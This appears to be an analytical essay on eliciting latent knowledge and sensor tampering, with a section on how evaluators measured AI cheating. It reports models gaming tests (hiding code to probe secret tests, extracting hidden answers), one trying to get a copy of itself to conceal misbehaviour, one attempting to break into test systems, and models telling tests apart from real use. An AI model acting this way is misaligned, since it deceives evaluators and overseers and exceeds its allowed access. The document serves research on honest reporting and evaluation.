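Suppose the second gauge works perfectly throughout training. One could give the AI a point either for making the best guess about the wind or for matching the second gauge. Both methods favour the same answers during training, so an AI that aims to match the gauge gets full marks for its answers about the wind. Then the gauge jams in a situation that training didn't include. The AI that aims to match it answers "no wind" in a gale, even though its own model may assign a much higher probability to a gale. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an *evaluation simulator*. The term generalises the human simulator by allowing any source of feedback in place of the human.

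Their proof follows the same steps for any evaluator and any environment. It relies on three assumptions:

- the training score corresponds to the evaluator's best guess;
- the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but does make some in other situations;
- for all the developers know, training may produce any agent that performs optimally in training.

The theorem shows that training *may* produce the evaluation simulator, but not how likely this is, so the paper's title, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, sounds stronger than the result. The result depends mostly on the third assumption, which may not hold for a training method that examines the agent's internal computation or favours honest agents for some other reason. Christiano and colleagues looked for such methods, for example by penalising reporters for complexity or for time spent computing, and found a possible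 counterexample to each one they tried.

A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If an agent can learn to predict those mistakes, *every* agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. This conclusion is stronger, but it requires extra conditions, including that the agent's answers not affect anything in the environment that the score depends on. A vault's reporter could easily break this condition, since people use its answers to choose which plan to carry out and may later score it on what they find. Random mistakes are less harmful, because an agent that can't predict them may still do best by being honest.

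### Which variable is the diamond?

In this framework, every variable has a unique name, and a question is one of those names. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent have the same variables and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. They acknowledge that this leaves out ontology mismatch.

The assumption matters a great deal for the realist because, if the predictor's model has no variable for the diamond, "the most probable value of the variable asked about" refers to nothing and the definition of honesty doesn't apply. Friedl and colleagues raise this problem themselves, asking what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's model of the world. Truthfulness has a similar problem if M* contains only fields, because someone still has to specify which arrangements of fields count as a diamond.

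The answer might lie in the models themselves. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent whose goals are stated in one model of the world and who then adopts another. It proposes a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one, so that the agent can value a new state s at U(φ(s)), where U gives the values of the old states. The map should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labeled, and should make their predictions about sensory data as similar as possible. Christiano and colleagues think this is open to counterexamples like those they found for their own methods, though they note that it was never meant to work in the worst case. Similar predictions about sensory data are weak evidence that the map is correct when somebody is forging the data.

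*Natural Latents* (2025) proves that translation is sometimes possible. It considers two agents that make the same predictions about what they observe but may explain their observations by different latent variables. The paper notes, following Quine, that models with very different internal structures can make the same predictions. It then gives conditions that guarantee that one agent's latent variable is a function of the other's. Roughly, the variable has to account for whatever separate parts of the observations have in common, and any one of those parts has to be enough to work out its value. The theorems still hold approximately when the conditions are only approximately met.

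In the earlier example of two vaults with the same readings, any variable we can work out from the footage has the same value in both. So the theorem may guarantee a translation for "what the cameras jointly show", but it can't guarantee one for "where the stone is" when the forgery is perfect. The paper also cites evidence that people and AI systems tend to form similar concepts. If that holds for predictors, ontology mismatch may be milder in practice than in the worst case.

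### How clear cases can fix reference

A realist can reply that words don't get their reference from the structure of anybody's model. People learned "diamond" by dealing with diamonds, and the word refers to that kind of stone. Putnam and Kripke treat "gold" the same way. In Kripke's similar account of names, people attach a name to a person or thing and later speakers pick it up from earlier ones, so someone who knows almost nothing about Shakespeare can still refer to him.

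Several philosophers have applied this idea to language models. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the natural history of the text a model learns from may be enough to connect the model's words to the world. On this view, a model can refer to the mathematician Peano if it belongs to a community that uses "Peano" for him. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) compares simple text generators to photocopiers, whose copies have meaning because of where the original came from. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) also holds that reference doesn't depend on how a symbol fits into a neural network's computations.

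*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that history is not enough. Kripke thought that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from, and it is doubtful whether a language model intends anything. This objection matters little in the vault case. The owner asks the question, and she can decide that "yes" means the diamond is there, just as the builder of a smoke alarm decides what the siren means even though the siren intends nothing.

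The realist has a good account of what makes the reporter's answer true. But the direct translator and the human simulator use the same words to refer to the same things. When the human simulator answers "yes" after a theft, its answer is about the diamond and is false. A reporter's honesty depends on which of the predictor's variables it consults, and the history of the word "diamond" doesn't determine which ones it should consult.

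Clear cases can help here too. Suppose a very simple predictor has two yes-or-no variables, u and v, and nobody knows what they represent. People in the room record where the stone is while the predictor follows events:

| What people in the room know | u | v | Diamond on pedestal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lens, stone in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear lens, stone removed | No | Yes | No |
| Photograph of the diamond over the lens, stone removed | Yes | No | No |
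| Photograph of an empty pedestal over the lens, stone in place | No | No | Yes |

The diamond is there exactly when u and v have the same value, though neither variable alone represents "the diamond is there". In the first two cases, u alone would also show whether the diamond is there. The third case rules out using u alone, because u follows the picture on the screen. The owner found this out without needing the word "working" and without the predictor needing a ready-made concept of a diamond.

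A real predictor may have millions of variables, and very many functions of them could fit any finite list of clear cases. Some of these functions would follow the footage and make exceptions for the tricks on the list. Christiano and colleagues suggest a further test in their informal account of what a model "knows". Some feature of the predictor's computation should be robustly correlated with the diamond's presence, and this correlation should help explain why the predictor does well. If the photograph over the lens will fall off next week, a predictor can forecast the empty pedestal behind it only if it has somehow kept track of the theft. A variable that only follows the current picture wouldn't help with that.

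This test comes closer to what a realist wants, because it depends on what a variable does for the predictor as well as whether it fits a list. But someone applying it has to know where the diamond was in enough cases, so the choice of a trusted set matters as much as before. The test is also harder to apply to a photograph that never falls off. Christiano and colleagues admit that they don't know how to check their criteria in an arbitrary situation. They hope that people who saw the true correspondence would find it obvious, but they want a procedure for recognising it in any model and don't have one. They warn that when the translation is more complicated than the predictor, a reporter could make up the structure its inspectors are looking for.

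Clear cases also leave some questions open, even for someone who knows everything that happened. Christiano and colleagues contrast a quick swap of the diamond for a fake with a theft in which someone replaces its atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years. The quick swap is plainly a robbery, but past dealings with diamonds may not determine whether the owner still has *her* diamond after the slow replacement. Better sensors wouldn't settle that question, so she would have to decide what she had wanted to keep.

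## Where the views part and what evidence bears on it

What the owner wanted to keep has no bearing on four other disagreements, over what "working" needs to mean, how sensors fail, what clear cases settle and what a predictor represents. The views described so far commit their holders to different answers:

| View | Does "working" need its own explanation? | Are sensor errors unrelated? | Do clear cases settle new kinds of case? | Must the predictor represent "the sensor works"? |
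|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working sensors define the fact | Yes | A majority rule must assume that most never fail together | No, the definition has to | Yes |
| One theory defines both terms | Only as part of the theory | Sensors must mostly work, but may fail together | Only with general claims about causes | Something must fit the whole theory |
| A reading counts if it has its normal cause | No, past cases replace it | No assumption, but the trusted cases must be nearly clean | Yes, through shared causes | No, but it must represent the normal cause |
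| Sensors are only evidence | No | It depends on the sensors | Often, for what words mean | No, but it must carry information about the diamond |

### Whether "working" needs its own explanation

A supporter of the sensor standard has to define a "working" camera without mentioning the diamond, while a realist can define it as one that is accurate.

Which view is right depends on whether the standard is meant to say what a report means, label training data or check a finished reporter. If it is meant to say what a report means, the demand for an independent explanation is fair. A single specification that excluded every forgery without mentioning diamonds would meet that demand. Attempts so far have either failed to exclude a glass copy or ended up describing a diamond's lattice. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will succeed, but it doesn't prove that no one will.

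Labelling requires much less. Suppose one team of labellers follows a forty-line blueprint of a working camera, while another asks only whether the camera was right. If their labels match, the two teams will train the same reporter, because training uses only the labels. The second team still needs evidence other than the footage in question, because a labeller who counts a camera as working whenever it shows the diamond she expected will label the diamond "safe" in every theft hidden by convincing fake footage.

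An explanation in other terms is useful for checking even if it has gaps, because an inspector can reject a camera with tape on its lens before she knows where the diamond is. But a camera that passes her inspection can still mislead. Software tests have the same weakness, since they can run exactly as their makers intended and still pass poor code. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives AI agents real programming problems and runs automated tests on their code. METR, a Berkeley organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Notes* that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed.

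### Whether sensors fail separately

Defenders of using many sensors expect the sensors to fail independently, while critics expect a capable search over plans to find one that makes all the readings wrong at once.

These expectations lead to very different estimates of how often the diamond is gone when every camera shows it. Suppose that 1% of plans keep the diamond safe, and that three cameras always show it when it is there. If each camera independently shows a diamond in 5% of the cases where it is gone, then the diamond is gone in about 1.2% of the cases where all three show one. If coordinated tampering also makes all three show a diamond in 1% of the cases where it is gone, that 1.2% rises to about 50%.

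A simulated vault, where the experimenters know what happened to the diamond, could show which figure is closer to the truth. They would have to repeat the test with stronger and stronger searches, because a weak search may never find the coordinated fakes. If the figure stayed near 1.2%, that would support the defenders, at least for vaults of that kind.

Evaluations of AI models already provide some evidence. A test score is a kind of sensor reading, and a model can sometimes get a good score without doing the task.

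### The measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, but could not say how capable the model was on METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

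To estimate it, researchers first time people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks. The model then tries each task, around eight times according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and the researchers fit a curve relating its success rate to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

Prob(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. The current version uses over a hundred software tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

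Sol often got its passes by cheating. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating in Sol more often than in any other public model it had run with the same tool-use software.

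A pass mark doesn't show how a model got its answer, so finding these cases meant examining what Sol did. METR's post doesn't describe how this was done. OpenAI had given METR access to Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also mentions automated monitors for catching cheating.

The evaluators then had to choose what to do with the runs in which they had detected cheating. A made-up example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a model passes 90% of its runs on one-hour tasks. In ten runs on 16-hour tasks, it passes four honestly, passes four by cheating and fails two. Fitting the curve to these results gives the horizons in the third column, next to METR's estimates for Sol:

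| Runs with cheating | Example: pass rate at 16 hours | Example: horizon | METR's estimate for Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40% | 10 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 67% | 57 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 80% | 1,830 hours | Over 270 hours | None reported |

In the bottom row of the example, success drops only from 90% to 80% between one-hour and 16-hour tasks. At that slope, the curve reaches 50% far beyond the longest task.

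METR did not consider any of its three figures robust. It usually counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours, but a model that copied an answer might have been able to work it out. Counting cheating as success gives a figure far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the cheating runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would be most informative about a strong model.

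Cheating was not the only source of uncertainty. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks a model can't do to put an upper limit on its ability, and Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. But Sol's estimate changes by a factor of at least 24 depending on how the cheating runs are treated. The lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out, and the highest puts it far ahead.

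The recorded passes are the same in all three rows, so the scores alone could not show which runs were valid. METR also had to rely on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge Sol's ability. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. This seems reasonable, but those benchmarks may have had invalid runs too, and the long-term trend can't show whether Sol departs from it.

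### What the cheating shows about sensor errors

Discarding the runs in which Sol cheated left several long tasks with no runs at all, which suggests that the cheating was concentrated in particular tasks. If METR ran each task about eight times and Sol cheated in half of all runs at random, it would cheat in all eight runs of only about one task in 256, so chance is hard to accept as the explanation. More likely, a task with a loophole has it in every run. Repeating the run then adds little, just as twenty cameras add little over one if they all send their footage to the same recorder.

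Later tests by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, partly support the defenders of separate sensors. Models had to find strings of characters hidden in simulated computer systems, and in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. But more capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks the details of training matter a lot.

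Other figures also vary widely between models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measured how often models pursue a score instead of the task's goal. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers may therefore be able to train much of this behaviour away.

A low rate of detected cheating is reassuring only if the cheating has stopped. METR warns that future models with far fewer visible faults may have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Such training also doesn't address a separate problem with the vault, whose search can select a taped lens even if no part of the system is inclined to cheat.

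AISI used a language model as a monitor to read the full record of each run for cheating, and compared its verdicts with cases that people had already identified. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts. People also review the records for the capability results that AISI publishes. The tested models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking them was not a reliable alternative.

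AISI had set up one evaluation wrongly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's test systems, which set off a security alert. An evaluator could include impossible tasks on purpose. She would know that any pass on one was a false reading without having to judge how the model got it.

Human attempts raise a similar question about what to count. METR bases the human time for a task on successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that taking failed human attempts into account raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. Multiplying every model's horizon by the same number would leave the doubling time unchanged. How cheating is counted could change it, because some models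 cheat much more than others.

### Whether clear cases settle new ones

On one view, last month's footage is enough to determine whether a camera with tape over its lens is working, even if the owner has never seen a lens taped over.

The opposing view is that too many rules fit any list of examples. If ten yes-or-no facts describe a situation completely, there are 1,024 possible situations. A list that covers 1,000 of them leaves 24 open, so 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) rules still fit the list.

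Both views can be right, because the first is about what people mean and the second is about what a machine might learn. People don't take all 16.8 million rules seriously as accounts of what they meant by "working". Training may still produce a reporter that follows one of the bad rules, a possibility that the 2026 theorem on evaluation simulators leaves open.

Even what people mean by a word like "cheating" is sometimes unsettled. When AISI asked models about actions it counted as cheating, the models often described those actions as allowed, and AISI thinks some of these answers may be genuine misunderstandings. Searching the internet for a solution is cheating in one test and ordinary research in another. Examples from the first test can't show whether it is cheating in the second, because that depends on the rules someone chose. Tape on a lens is an easier case because its effect on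 the picture doesn't depend on anyone's rules.

If a reporter can recognise its training examples, it might learn the rule "answer honestly when this looks like a test", because that rule fits all of them. In a study summarised in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor examined 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. The study compared two kinds of test, not tests with real use, so it doesn't show that any model follows such a rule.

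A useful experiment would test a reporter on kinds of tampering left out of its training. Researchers could train it on taped lenses and cut cables, then test it on replicas and replayed footage. Before the test, several people who know everything that happened would judge independently whether each sensor worked. If they disagree, the clear cases haven't settled what counts as a working sensor in the new ones, and the reporter has no right answer to find. If they agree and the reporter gets it wrong, the training is at fault. Good results on many kinds of tampering would justify some confidence about similar kinds, but researchers can't test forgeries nobody has thought of.

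### Whether the predictor represents a working sensor

The best reason to expect that something inside the predictor corresponds to "the sensor works" is that the predictor has to forecast both accurate and misleading footage.

One can accept this and still doubt that the predictor groups sensor faults into a single category. It might track tape, fog, loose cables and a hundred other faults separately. People group them because they want cameras to show what is in a room, and forecasting pixels doesn't obviously require that interest. The predictor can also discard information about a forgery that will never affect a later reading, and forecast just as well.

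The 2023 tampering benchmarks provide some evidence of grouping, because a classifier trained on disagreements between measurements also detected some fakes in which all the measurements agreed.

Language models seem to have a concept of an invalid test, at least sometimes. AISI quotes reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview about whether an action would be cheating. In some cases the model then took the action, and in others it didn't. But models often cheated without writing anything about it, so their written reasoning is an incomplete guide to what they represent. Language models have also learned from human writing, which contains many discussions of cheating and broken instruments. A predictor trained only on footage and actions would lack that help, so ontology mismatch could be much worse for it.

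To test for such a representation directly, researchers could find a part of the predictor that seems to record whether camera 1 works and switch it from "working" to "broken". The forecasts for camera 1 should then stop depending on what is on the pedestal, while the forecasts for the pressure plate should stay the same. A part that did this for tape, fog and cut cables alike would be a good candidate for "the sensor works", especially in a predictor that had never seen human text. Failing to find such a part would be weaker evidence, since it might exist in a form the researchers didn't know how to look for.
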